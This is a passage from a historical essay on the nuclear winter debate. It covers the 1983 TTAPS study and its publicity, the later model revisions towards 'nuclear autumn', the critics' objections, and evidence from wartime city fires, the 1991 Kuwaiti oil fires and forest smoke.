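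The case for fewer warheads does not depend on any of this. Fewer warheads mean less smoke under every model, and a government that accepts there is even a modest chance of climatic disaster has a reason to want fewer. But the calculation could not justify a promise that disaster was impossible below a particular number. By 1985 the range had become narrower in retellings, and *Reason* told its readers that Sagan wanted fewer than 1,000 weapons.

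### *The Day After*

*The Day After*, the film many people now associate with nuclear winter, originated separately. Brandon Stoddard, an executive at ABC, commissioned it, Edward Hume wrote it, and Nicholas Meyer directed it. Meyer shot most of it in and around Lawrence, Kansas, in the late summer of 1982, well before the TTAPS group brought its results to Cambridge, so he could not have based it on them.

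The story follows ordinary people near Kansas City: a surgeon played by Jason Robards, a farming family, students at the university in Lawrence and an airman from a nearby missile silo. News bulletins report a crisis over Berlin that turns into a war in Germany. Then the characters see American missiles rising from the fields around them and realise that Soviet ones will soon arrive. The film never makes clear who fired first. After the explosions, the survivors sicken from fallout, the hospital runs short of supplies and order breaks down. The surgeon, dying of radiation sickness, returns to the ruins of his house. Closing text warns viewers that a real attack would probably be worse.

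The film does not depict nuclear winter. Ash falls and the light is murky, but there is no lasting darkness, no summer frost and no famine in distant countries. The farmers worry about contaminated soil, not cold. In the discussion afterwards, which Ted Koppel chaired, Sagan told viewers that the reality would be worse than the film because of nuclear winter. The other panellists were Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, William F. Buckley and the writer Elie Wiesel. Sagan thanks McNamara and Scowcroft in *Foreign Affairs* for discussing or reviewing an earlier version of his article, so both already knew the argument or soon would.

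Disputes over ABC's film The Day After began well before the broadcast. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, fought the network's censors over cuts, and ABC reduced the planned production from two nights to one. Conservative groups called the film propaganda for a nuclear freeze, a halt to building new weapons, and put pressure on advertisers. Many advertisers declined to buy time, and ABC showed no commercials after the bombs fell in the film. Supporters of the freeze organised group viewings. Reagan watched a copy some weeks before the broadcast, which drew one of the largest audiences for any American television film.

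This affects the claim Harris and Raskin make about the film. If *The Day After* changed minds, it did so with blast, burns and radiation, which nobody seriously disputed in 1983, so its success would be little evidence that a new and uncertain scientific prediction can persuade the public. The *Parade* article would be better evidence of that if it changed minds. The two reached the public three weeks apart, so it is hard to credit either one with a change in opinion between the summer of 1983 and the following year.

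### Publicity before publication

In April 1983, the month of the closed review, the organisers of the Washington conference hired the public relations firm Porter & Novelli, according to *Reason*. The magazine based its account on an interview that the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, gave to a journal for science writers. Porter put the final cost of the campaign at $100,000. The work included trying to arrange coverage in *Parade* and on Phil Donahue's television talk show. Porter had worried about competition from two big stories in late October, the bombing of the US Marines' quarters in Beirut and the American invasion of Grenada. In the end he thought they had helped, because restrictions on covering the invasion meant reporters came back from Grenada with little to write about, and nuclear winter gave them a subject.

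*Reason* considered it very unusual to pay for and launch a campaign before the study had appeared in a journal. It compared the arrangement to stock-market manipulation and claimed, without giving a figure, that most scientists thought such arrangements destructive to honest inquiry. Smithsonian magazine says that some scientists resented Sagan's use of his fame for advocacy, and that in public he focused on the most extreme predictions. Critics later accused the group of bad faith.

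Sagan's reasons for going ahead seem clear. He thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity, and some officials in Washington thought the United States could win one or at least survive it. He did not believe a journal article alone would reach them. He could also say that the work had already passed a harder test than review by the two or three referees an ordinary journal might use. He told *Parade* readers that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised it, and in *Foreign Affairs* he counted half a dozen calculations that confirmed it.

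This is a good answer to the charge that Sagan announced unreviewed work, but it does not address the complaint that outsiders could not check it. For 54 days, which included the Washington conference and the ABC broadcast, a physicist who had not been in Cambridge could read that land temperatures would fall to −25 °C but could not look up the area burned, the fuel or the smoke per tonne. Outsiders also could not see what the reviewers had objected to. Sagan reported only that arguments remained "on points of detail".

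Delaying the *Parade* article until the paper came out on 23 December would have set the campaign back eight weeks and broken its tie to the conference. The article would still have described the model incorrectly. The main effect of the paper's later publication was that few readers could notice the error.

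## The nuclear autumn critique and the charge of exaggeration

After the TTAPS paper was published, other scientists began to address its most obvious gap, which was that it left out weather. Groups at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado and at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory each added smoke to the same general circulation model. The US Air Force had its own scientists follow the work, and *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988) compared the results. The predicted cooling became milder. Some critics went further and accused the TTAPS group of misrepresenting science for political ends, which is a separate charge that needs its own evidence.

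### Oceans, winds and rain

Covey, Schneider and Thompson, all at NCAR, ran the model for July, April and January with a band of smoke fixed between 30 and 60 degrees north. Over days 10 to 15, land under the band was about 25 °C colder than normal in July, 18 °C in April and 4 °C in January, when there is little sunlight for the smoke to block. In the July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees fell below freezing within ten days. Western Europe and the western United States cooled much less, because sea air moved inland above the cold surface and turbulence mixed its heat downward.

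In the TTAPS baseline case, the temperature on land fell to −23 °C after three weeks, about 36 °C below the 13 °C that the group later took as the normal annual average. According to Muench and colleagues, the TTAPS paper itself suggested reducing the cooling by a third because its model left out the ocean, which gives a drop of 24 °C. That is close to the NCAR figure for July, although NCAR's smoke was about twice as thick in the areas it covered. In NCAR's January results, the nuclear winter nearly disappeared.

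Nobody knew exactly how much the ocean would reduce the cooling. When Robert Cess and his colleagues imitated the NCAR experiment in a model from Oregon State University, the land cooled by about 7 °C more than it had in the NCAR model. They attributed most of the difference to the way the NCAR model mixed heat down to the ground, which already worried the NCAR group.

In 1985 Thompson used a model in which wind carried the smoke. He released 180 Tg over the industrial regions of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and sunlight lifted some of it above 20 kilometres. Within ten days at least some smoke covered nearly everything north of 10°N. The July cooling was still 23 °C, so spreading the smoke hardly weakened it. With a third as much smoke the cooling was 14 °C, and with three times as much it was only 26 °C. When Thompson started all the smoke below 2 kilometres, it rose within about five days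 and then behaved much like the smoke in his other runs. But his model did not let rain remove smoke.

Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos added rain to their model. In their July run with 170 Tg of smoke, rain removed 40 per cent of the smoke in the first six days but very little after that. The sunlit smoke had heated the air so much that the top of the weather layer sank by 5 to 7 kilometres, leaving most of the remaining smoke in hot, dry air where clouds could not form. After 40 days, 36 per cent of the smoke was still aloft, compared with only 14 per cent in the January run, when sunlight was weaker.

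A small amount of smoke also disappeared quickly in summer. Of 5 Tg released in July, 7 per cent remained after 40 days, compared with 35 per cent when 60 Tg was released. This gives some support to Sagan's idea that the effects become much worse beyond a certain point, since only thick smoke protects itself from rain. But the change is gradual and depends on the season, so it doesn't supply the safe number of warheads he wanted.

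| Simulation | Smoke | What it added | Cooling of northern land |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 225 Tg | Single column, average sunlight | 36 °C, or 24 °C with the ocean correction |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Fixed band | Oceans, winds, seasons | 25 °C in July, 4 °C in January |
| Thompson, 1985 | 180 Tg | Smoke that moves | 23 °C in July |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | 170 Tg | Rain | 20 °C in July |

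In the TTAPS baseline, temperatures stayed below freezing for three months. The new simulations covered only 20 to 40 days, so they are weaker evidence of how long the cold would last.

All of these modellers had to assume how high the fires would send the smoke. William Cotton of Colorado State University simulated a fierce city fire on an unstable June day in Denver, and 44 per cent of the smoke rose above the weather layer. Robert Banta, one of the Air Force authors, repeated the simulation with more typical air and got 20 per cent. In completely dry air almost none rose that high, because most of the lift comes from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. With a fire only a tenth as hot, most of the smoke stayed low. Muench and colleagues thought these weaker fires were probably more typical of a modern city. If they were right, a winter war would do little to the climate,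 and the effect of even a summer war would depend on sunlight lifting the smoke before rain removed it.

### The National Research Council

In December 1984 a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, published its own assessment. George Carrier of Harvard chaired the 18-member committee, and 29 other scientists contributed. Their baseline case was a 6,500-megaton war that produced 180 Tg of smoke. The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the land in the northern temperate zone, but stressed how uncertain the numbers were.

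One of the committee's main assumptions was that rain would remove half of the smoke early on. Banta's simulations suggested that the clouds above the fires would remove much less, in most cases under 5 per cent. Muench and colleagues still kept the committee's figure of half, because ordinary storms would remove more smoke before the plumes merged. Patchy smoke might also cause rain. Brian Golding and his colleagues at the British Meteorological Office used a regional model to simulate a patch of smoke 150 kilometres across, which was too small for the global models to represent. Within 12 hours, the heated air had risen and formed a cloud thick enough for rain.

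With half the smoke gone, the Air Force authors' low, middle and high estimates of optical depth were 0.2, 2 and 10, which would let through 82 per cent, 14 per cent and 0.004 per cent of direct sunlight respectively. A scientist who accepted all the physics could therefore still expect anything from a hazy summer to near-total darkness.

### From winter to autumn

Thompson and Schneider (1986) presented the new results in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had published his policy article. Their latest model included rain, smoke particles that clump together, scattered light and the infrared heat that smoke sends back to the ground. That heat alone made the surface about 6 °C warmer.

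Thompson and Schneider concluded that the worst global outcomes, including human extinction, were now extremely improbable. They also rejected the sharp threshold, and with it the argument that nuclear winter by itself required deep cuts in weapons. They still thought the climate effects mattered, because crops are far more sensitive to cold than people are, and countries outside the war could lose harvests and imports and go hungry.

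People began to call this milder result "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall". The name describes the temperature fairly well, but it makes the consequences sound harmless. Russell Seitz, the theory's most persistent critic and a visiting scholar at Harvard in 1986, reprints his attack from that year on his web page *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*. He reports that Schneider told a meeting in February 1986 to expect July temperatures a little above 50 °F (10 °C) in the middle of America after a severe war. Seitz compared this with the coolest days of summer and declared the theory dead.

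Normal summer land temperatures are around 25 °C, so Schneider's figure meant a fall of up to 15 °C, to 10 °C (50 °F). American agronomists count no growth in maize below that temperature. A few such days would be a cool spell, but several weeks of them in July would ruin the crop, even without frost. Seitz discussed the temperature but not its effect on the harvest.

People came to see "nuclear autumn" as a refutation partly because the dispute had always been about the word "winter" as well as the estimates. Sagan had publicized the effect as a winter, and Schneider, who had done much of the work on the milder version, said it was not one. In January 1990 the *New York Times* headlined its report on the TTAPS group's revision "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Schneider told the paper, "I would call it nuclear fall, not winter", in a passage reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*.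 He added that the group's numbers had more or less converged with his own and that he no longer had a major problem with them.

Supporters of the hypothesis also declared the debate settled, but in their favor. One wrote in *The Scientist* that the political issue had ended in 1988, when the United Nations accepted a report on the climatic effects of nuclear war without dissent. Neither a UN vote nor an article in *Foreign Affairs* can settle how much smoke a burning city produces.

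### The revision of 1990

Turco and colleagues now expected midsummer land temperatures in the northern middle latitudes to fall by 10 to 20 °C on average, with local falls of up to 35 °C. The most recent simulations they reviewed gave average cooling of about 13 °C for smoke with an absorption optical depth of 1, and 22 °C for a depth of 3. In winter they expected cooling of only several degrees. They also described a danger that was not in the 1983 results. The heated smoke could push ozone out of the northern stratosphere and speed up its destruction, removing 40 to 50 per cent of the ozone there within 20 days.

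Several of their original inputs had changed a lot, in different directions.

| Quantity | 1983 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction timber and some other fuels | Early estimates | A half to a third as much |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | About 0.5% | Five to six times higher |
| Removed by rain above the fires | 25–50% of smoke | 10–25% of soot |
| Average absorption optical depth | About 1.4 | About 2.3 |

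The group said that these adjustments had largely cancelled out and that no predicted effect had changed by more than a factor of two. Whether that is fair depends on which 1983 figure one uses. The uncorrected fall of 36 °C is 2.8 times the 13 °C in the middle case of 1990. For their comparison, Turco and colleagues halved the 1983 figure to allow for the oceans, which gives 18 °C, well within a factor of two. They were entitled to this correction, since they credited it to the 1983 paper, but readers of *Parade* had seen an uncorrected temperature of −25 °C.

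The *New York Times* got the comparison wrong in the group's favour. It reported that the 1983 paper had predicted a "reduction" of 15 to 25 °C, but the abstract had given −15 to −25 °C as the temperature itself. Anyone relying on that article would have thought the forecast had changed by about five degrees.

Richard Small, who studied fuel loads at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, thought Turco and colleagues' central estimate of 5,075 Tg of burned fuel was still too high. From building plans and records, he calculated that at most 1,475 Tg could burn in the United States, even if every Soviet weapon worked and everything flammable caught fire. He expected less to burn in either Europe or the Soviet Union, and even three times his American maximum is 4,425 Tg, below the group's estimate. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, put Small's latest smoke estimates into a standard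 model and got a midsummer cooling of about 9 °C. By 1990, most of the remaining disagreement was about the fires, and better weather models could not resolve it.

### Singer and Teller

S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Virginia, published the earliest criticism that the Air Force team found, in the *Wall Street Journal* of 3 February 1984. He conceded that Sagan's scenario might be correct but thought it too uncertain to be useful. There and in letters to *Nature* and *Science*, he argued that smoke, gases and water vapour would trap so much of the ground's heat that the surface might even warm. The TTAPS group replied that this infrared effect was too small to matter. Later models showed strong cooling in summer, so Singer was wrong about the likely direction of the temperature change. But the infrared effect turned out to be about 6 °C, which can make the difference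 between a field freezing or not, so the group was wrong to dismiss it.

Singer also thought that smouldering fires would keep the land warm. He calculated that burning an ounce of fuel per square foot each day would release 50 watts per square metre. Thompson, Schneider and Covey answered that this heat might well be noticeable close to the fires, but that it averaged about 1 watt per square metre over all the land between 30 and 70 degrees north, compared with 200 to 300 watts per square metre of lost sunlight.

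Edward Teller, a physicist who helped create the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Nature* in August 1984 that the NCAR group had found 2 to 10 times less cooling than the TTAPS group. The NCAR cooling was half the raw TTAPS figure of 36 °C in April, a ninth of it in January, and about two-thirds of it in July, when northern crops are in the field. The July result is outside Teller's range. Teller called severe climatic change "dubious rather than robust" but accepted that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter.

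He also doubted that smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for months, *Reason* reported in 1985, because the atmosphere contains about 10,000 times as much water as the smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and that water cycles through as rain roughly once a week. The Los Alamos runs suggest that he was about right for January and for small amounts of smoke, but in July the hot smoke ends up above nearly all of the water. Fresh soot also resists wetting. In laboratory tests that Turco and colleagues cite, water condensed on 25 to 75 per cent of wood-smoke particles but on only about 1 per cent of soot particles from kerosene.

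These were ordinary scientific objections. Some of them improved the calculation, and none of them required anybody to have been dishonest.

### Did the group exaggerate?

Seitz thought that politics had distorted the work from the start. In 1986 articles in *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal*, he described the Earth in the TTAPS model as a dry, featureless billiard ball under a sun that never set and shone at a third of its strength. The description is accurate, though unkind. Sagan had not mentioned these simplifications in his *Parade* article.

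Seitz's argument from probability is much weaker. He compared the calculation to forty coin tosses that all had to land heads, and said the odds approached those of being dealt a royal flush. Those odds are far apart, since the probability of forty heads in a row is about one in 1.1 trillion and that of a royal flush is about one in 650,000. More importantly, most of the steps in the calculation are quantities, not events that either happen or don't. If the fires produce a third less smoke than expected, the land cools somewhat less, and an error elsewhere may offset the difference.

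He also claimed that the group had leaned towards the worst case in dozens of its inputs. If that were true, one would expect later research to move nearly all of them in the milder direction. The estimate of fuel did move that way, but the estimates of the share that becomes soot and the share that survives the early rain moved the other way. This test is imperfect because the TTAPS group made the revisions itself. Better evidence comes from the spring of 1984, when the Air Force team visited Los Alamos, Livermore, NCAR and NASA's Ames centre. It reported apparently unanimous agreement that researchers had acted responsibly and had chosen middle values where data were missing. Toon worked at Ames, so one of those four opinions was not independent. The 100-megaton war, which was the case with the greatest political use, also looks like an exception to the choice of middle values. As *Reason*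 pointed out, the TTAPS group assumed more smoke per tonne of burned fuel for it than for the baseline war.

The complaint about missing details holds up better. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, made it before Seitz did, in March 1984. He called the TTAPS paper "less than convincing", partly because the promised account of its assumptions had not appeared and partly because such a simple model probably overstated the cold. Seitz says that the paper replaced 136 pages of data with a reference marked "in preparation", and that the data were never published. A longer account did exist, since the group's 1990 article lists a March 1983 report from R&D Associates, Turco's employer. But company reports are hard to find, and the assumptions behind such large claims should have been published in a journal.

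Seitz also criticised the closed review of April 1983. He says that Sagan refused to release the transcript and sent questionnaires to the nearly 100 participants but published only a couple of dozen favourable comments. The organisers said they had closed the meeting to the press to prevent sensationalism and premature disclosure. That explains why they excluded reporters, but not why the transcript was withheld after the results had appeared in *Parade*.

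The most damaging evidence concerns extinction. According to Seitz, Sagan quoted in *Foreign Affairs* a sentence from the biologists' companion paper that described a mass extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs as "likely" in almost any realistic superpower war. The version published in *Science* omitted that sentence and said only that human extinction could not be excluded, so Sagan was probably quoting a draft. In 1990 Turco told the *New York Times* that he expected civilisation to collapse but the human race to survive, and he attributed the idea of extinction to "others, including Carl Sagan". Sagan therefore made a stronger claim in public than at least one of his co-authors would support. He also left the ocean correction out of *Parade* although he knew about it. It is fair to call this exaggeration, but it was in the publicity and was mostly Sagan's.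 There is no comparable evidence that the group falsified its calculation.

Turco criticised work that supported him, which suggests that he cared about more than the campaign. In 1984 *Science* quoted his harsh remarks about the Soviet simulation, which Sagan's side had presented as independent confirmation in autumn 1983. Aleksandrov, who ran the simulation, said his computer was ten times as fast as an IBM personal computer but had less memory. Turco later said his remarks had sounded too harsh, and he praised Aleksandrov for making the first calculation of its kind.

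### The critics' own politics

Turco dismissed Seitz and Rathjens in 1990 as "nonspecialists with political axes to grind". Some of the critics did have strong political commitments. Teller was a leading advocate of Reagan's missile defence programme, and Oreskes and Conway argue that its supporters attacked Sagan because his conclusions threatened it. Seitz warned that belief in nuclear winter would weaken NATO's will to defend itself. According to the article in *Reason*, the science was doubtful but, if right, strengthened the case for missile defence, civil defence and the neutron bomb. In *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, Brian Martin (1988) observed that people used the results to promote their stands on nuclear policy, while most of the scientists involved tried to define their science as separate from politics.

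The explanation fits Rathjens badly, because he chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for arms control, and would have had good political reasons to welcome the theory. Seitz quotes him as calling it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, wrote in *Nature* in January 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". A wish for more missiles does not explain either man's view of the smoke. Teller's politics also have no bearing on whether he was right about the amount of water in the air.

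Seitz also quoted scathing private remarks that famous physicists, including Richard Feynman, Freeman Dyson and Victor Weisskopf, had made about the TTAPS study. He gave no published source for them. Even if the quotations are accurate, none of the three explained which number he thought was wrong.

The novelist Michael Crichton repeated these remarks in January 2003 in a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, "Aliens Cause Global Warming", which made nuclear winter a standard example of politicised science. Crichton compared the theory to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying mostly unknown factors. He said that a product of guesses can have any value, that a publicity campaign had replaced evidence, and that the failed forecast about Kuwait's burning oil wells had exposed the theory's weakness. He then applied the same reasoning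 to global warming.

Crichton's comparison has some force for the smoke estimates. In 1990 the TTAPS group's own estimates of the smoke's optical depth ranged from 0.24 to 10.4, a factor of more than forty. But by then researchers had burned timber, plastics and oil and weighed the soot, whereas nobody has measured how often life begins on other planets. The group estimated that even the lowest optical depth would cut the sunlight reaching the northern hemisphere by about a third. To argue that the effect would be harmless, Crichton needed to show that the smoke would be thinner than that or would not stay in the atmosphere, and he offered no calculation of either.

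## What real fires have shown

Several large fires have tested parts of the nuclear winter calculation. The cities that burned in the Second World War give some evidence about fuel and firestorms. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991, which Crichton took as proof that the theory was weak, tested how much soot burning oil gives off and whether sunlight can lift it. Forest fires have shown that smoke can reach the stratosphere. They have also shown how smoke lower in the atmosphere affects the temperature beneath it.

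### The cities of the Second World War

The firestorm that incendiary bombs started in Hamburg in July 1943 was as fierce as the one at Hiroshima in August 1945 and covered nearly the same area, 12 square kilometres compared with 13. At Hiroshima, the bomb's cloud rose to about 6 kilometres within minutes, but the fires below took up to three hours to grow into a firestorm, which released perhaps a thousand times as much energy as the bomb.

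Three days after Hiroshima, a more powerful bomb set much of Nagasaki on fire without causing a full firestorm. According to Scouras and colleagues, firestorms are more likely on flat ground, and Hiroshima lies on a river delta. Nagasaki lies in valleys between hills, which shielded some districts from the heat and helped keep the fires apart. A modeller who assumes a firestorm at every target will therefore overestimate how much smoke rises high into the air.

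Nobody measured how high the smoke rose over Hiroshima or Hamburg. American crews over Japan reported that hot air threw their bombers upward by 1,500 metres, so the updraughts were strong. But *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (Robock and Zambri, 2018) reports no known observation of wartime smoke entering the stratosphere directly. The paper cites a rule that a fire more than about 8 kilometres across should send soot there without sunlight heating the smoke. A circle of that width covers 50 square kilometres, about four times the area of the Hiroshima fire. Smoke from Hiroshima or Hamburg would probably have needed sunlight to lift it into the stratosphere, and most of the big raids took place at night.

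Robock and Zambri estimated the soot with a product much like the one at the start of this history. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5 per cent of the smoke. Robock and Zambri assumed that 1.6 per cent of the fuel became soot, that 80 per cent of the soot escaped the rain, and that half of the remainder reached the stratosphere:

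461 km² × 160 kg per m² × 0.016 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 Tg

The paper gives the fuel load as 1.6 kilograms per square metre, which is almost certainly a misprint for 160, because 1.6 would produce only a hundredth of the published result. Even 160 is a guess, and fairly high compared with the SCOPE assessment's 110 for large areas of some cities. Robock and Zambri applied a value for Hiroshima to all 69 cities, and they call their estimate extremely uncertain. They added about 0.15 Tg over 1944 and 1945 for Germany, where high explosive did much of the damage.

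By their estimate, this much soot should have cooled the Earth by 0.1 to 0.2 °C. Average temperatures normally vary by about 0.12 °C from one year to the next, so a drop of that size could easily happen by chance. Land temperatures did fall by about 0.1 °C in 1945, but the cold came at the beginning of the year, before most of the cities burned. Sea temperature records are unreliable for this period because sailors changed how they measured water temperature around the end of the war, which created a false drop of 0.3 °C.

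Two mountaintop observatories, in Chile and California, recorded slightly weaker sunlight in 1944 and 1945. The dimming was about half what 0.5 Tg of soot should have caused. If the instruments were accurate, Robock and Zambri had probably overestimated the amount of smoke.

Robock and his coauthor conclude that the wartime record does not count against nuclear winter, though Robock has been one of the theory's main defenders since the 1980s. The record doesn't support the theory either, but the temperatures do set a rough upper limit on the soot. By the same models, 5 Tg of soot would have cooled the Earth by about 1 °C, eight times the normal yearly variation, which would have been noticeable in the temperature record.

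### The forecasts for Kuwait

Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait began setting fire to oil installations in January 1991. On 22 January Sagan appeared on the ABC programme *Nightline* and said that he and his colleagues expected effects "very similar" to those of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which erupted in 1815 and ruined harvests in Europe and North America the next year. Discover (1992) quoted him as saying that this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia.

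Eight days later, Sagan and Turco published a more careful version, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), in the Los Angeles Times. They wrote that they could not be certain, but they considered the threat to the food of hundreds of millions of people likely enough to affect war plans. Smoke might cover South Asia and "perhaps" 20 to 40 per cent of the northern hemisphere. One night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. They did not expect the smoke to rise high enough to damage the ozone layer, and their comparison with Tambora was about how much sunlight would get through.

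Turco calculated that smoke would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and that the fires would keep replacing what the rain removed. Discover reports that he expected the Middle East to cool by up to 3 °C on average and the smoke over the rest of the hemisphere to be too thin to see. The main worry was the monsoon, which depends on the Tibetan plateau heating up each summer. Even slight cooling of the plateau might have stopped the rains.

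In Roylance (1991), *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, John Birks said it would take 300 to 500 wells, burning 2 million barrels of oil a day and giving off a million tonnes of soot in a month, to cause significant damage to the climate. He expected freezing temperatures wherever the resulting patchy clouds lingered for several days.

Singer, debating Sagan on *Nightline*, said that the smoke would rise only about 900 metres and that rain would remove it within three to five days. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and scientists at Livermore predicted little change in global temperature but possibly strong cooling near the fires. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud to the air on a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Richard Small, whose fuel estimates had already troubled the TTAPS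 group, thought most of the smoke would stop at about 3 kilometres.

### What the aircraft found

The retreating Iraqi army damaged 749 wells and other installations, and 610 of them burned. That was more than Birks had said it would take. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June, and *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reported the measurements.

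| | Forecast in January 1991 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oil burned per day | 2 million barrels (Birks) | 4.6 million barrels |
| Soot per day | About 33,000 tonnes (Birks) | About 3,400 tonnes |
| Height of the smoke | Upper troposphere (Turco) | Never above about 6 km |
| Cooling in the region | Up to 3 °C on average (Turco) | Bahrain 4 °C below normal in May |
| Asian monsoon | Possible failure (Sagan, Turco) | The monsoon arrived |

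The fires burned more than twice as much oil as Birks had assumed but gave off a tenth of the soot he expected, or about one twenty-third as much per barrel. The oil burned more cleanly than forecasters had thought. Salt from underground brine had also mixed with it, and some of the plumes were white.

About 100 kilometres from the fires, the thickest part of the smoke let through 10 per cent of the sunlight and absorbed most of the rest. Hobbs and Radke calculated that this should have warmed the smoke at a rate of 25 °C a day around noon, enough to make it rise. It did rise somewhat, but even smoke that had travelled 1,600 kilometres in two days stayed below 6 kilometres, and the stratosphere there begins at about 13. Stable layers of air near the ground had spread much of the smoke sideways. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain could remove them within days.

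Small amounts of smoke did travel a long way. *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014) used satellite data to follow the plume across the Sahara, at times as far as the North Atlantic. Hobbs and Radke thought the smoke reported over Hawaii and Wyoming was too thin to affect the climate.

Turco was roughly right about cooling under the smoke. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 11 °C below normal, and Bahrain, 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years. But he was badly wrong about the amount of soot and how far it would spread. Singer was right that the smoke would not last, although it rose several times higher than he had said. In a later account carried by the Independent Institute, he mentioned only that the smoke "rained out after a few days", not how high it had risen.

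Turco later complained to Discover that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out". That is fair for a two-minute appearance, but Sagan and Turco repeated the comparison with Tambora in print, where they had room to say that other groups expected much less. Small and the British forecasters came closer by using lower estimates of the soot or more detailed models of the winds, not a rival theory of smoke. Sagan later conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* that the forecast had been wrong and that Asia had escaped.

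### Does Kuwait say anything about cities?

Turco told Discover that the oil fires would make less than 1 per cent of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war, so comparing the two was "irrelevant". This partly answers people who think Kuwait refuted nuclear winter. The well fires were scattered across a desert and never merged into one large updraught. A dense city burning all at once would release its heat over a smaller area and could push smoke through the stable layers of air that stopped it in Kuwait. The low height of the Kuwaiti smoke is therefore weak evidence about firestorms, but better evidence about the weaker city fires that Muench and colleagues thought more typical.

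The soot measurements carry over more directly. In their 1990 revision, Turco and colleagues assumed that 3 to 10 per cent of burning petroleum becomes soot, with an average of 6 per cent. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in the combined plumes. They thought that pools of burning oil were a better match for a nuclear war, and two such pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8 per cent. Petroleum supplied about 34 per cent of the soot in the 1990 calculation. Replacing the 6 per cent with the two pool values reduces the total by

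0.34 × (1 − 2.8/6) ≈ 18 per cent, or 0.34 × (1 − 1.6/6) ≈ 25 per cent

Cutting the estimate by a fifth or a quarter is worthwhile, but the predicted result would still be a disaster. The cut would be larger if the same mistake affected the figures for wood and plastics, which the Kuwaiti oil fires could not test.

*Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) explained that the smoke had failed to lift itself because it was less black than scientists expected, but that expectation was for an oil fire. Scientists measure smoke's blackness by the share of the blocked light that it scatters instead of absorbing, so a lower number means blacker smoke. The share was 0.5 to 0.6 for the combined Kuwaiti plume, while the 1990 calculation had assumed 0.6 to 0.65 for burning cities. The smoke over the Gulf was thus at least as black as the smoke in the nuclear winter models, and it still did not climb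 far.

The most awkward result for the theory is that the Kuwaiti smoke did not climb as the smoke did in Thompson's 1985 simulation, where it began below 2 kilometres and rose within about five days. Thompson's model had no rain, and its smoke covered whole regions, whereas the Kuwaiti plume was about 40 kilometres wide near its source and could mix with clean air at its edges. The difference in scale may explain the different outcomes, but the Gulf measurements cannot confirm that. They do show that black smoke in strong sunlight does not always rise before rain removes it.

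### Smoke from forests

Forest fires are a better test of the step from smoke to cooling, because weather stations often lie under the plumes. *Surface cooling due to forest fire smoke* (Robock, 1991) examined smoke from fires in western Canada in 1981 and 1982, in China and Siberia in 1987, and in Yellowstone National Park in 1988. In all four cases the smoke cooled the air below it during the day but had no effect at night. Most frosts happen at night, so a few days of forest smoke are a poor guide to whether crops would freeze. Under thick smoke that lasted for weeks, the ground would gradually lose the heat that normally keeps nights mild.

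Forest fires have also settled an older doubt about whether smoke can rise as high as the stratosphere. A very hot fire can create its own thunderstorm, which carries smoke upward as an ordinary storm carries moist air. In 2001 a fire at Chisholm in Alberta sent smoke directly into the stratosphere this way. Robock and Zambri say the amount was about what they would expect from one firestorm the size of Hiroshima's. Forests hold much less fuel per square metre than city centres, so smoke evidently doesn't need a high fuel load to get that high. The weather matters a great deal, as it did in the simulated fires over Denver.

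In August 2017 fires in British Columbia produced a much larger plume. Instruments over central Europe detected extreme levels of the smoke in the stratosphere on 21 and 22 August. Robock and Zambri cite this as an observed case of sunlight lifting smoke from the upper troposphere into the stratosphere. That process had largely failed in Kuwait, but the British Columbian smoke began much higher, above most of the rain, so it had time to warm and rise. Smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 also reached the stratosphere.

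Eco-Business reported in *'Small' nuclear war could bring global cooling* that high winds carried the Canadian smoke around the whole hemisphere, and that Robock and his colleagues used it to test their models. The article says the fires produced 300,000 tonnes (0.3 Tg) of soot. That figure is more believable as the weight of all the smoke, because less than a third of the Kuwaiti smoke was soot, and forest smoke absorbs much less light than the Kuwaiti smoke did. Even if all 0.3 Tg had been soot, Robock and Zambri's figures imply a global cooling of only about 0.06 °C, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The same article estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would produce up to 15 Tg of smoke, 50 times as much, and that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg, 500 times as much.

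Landau-Taylor objects that smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. The models should be corrected for this, but most of that smoke was not soot, and soot may not last the same length of time as other smoke.

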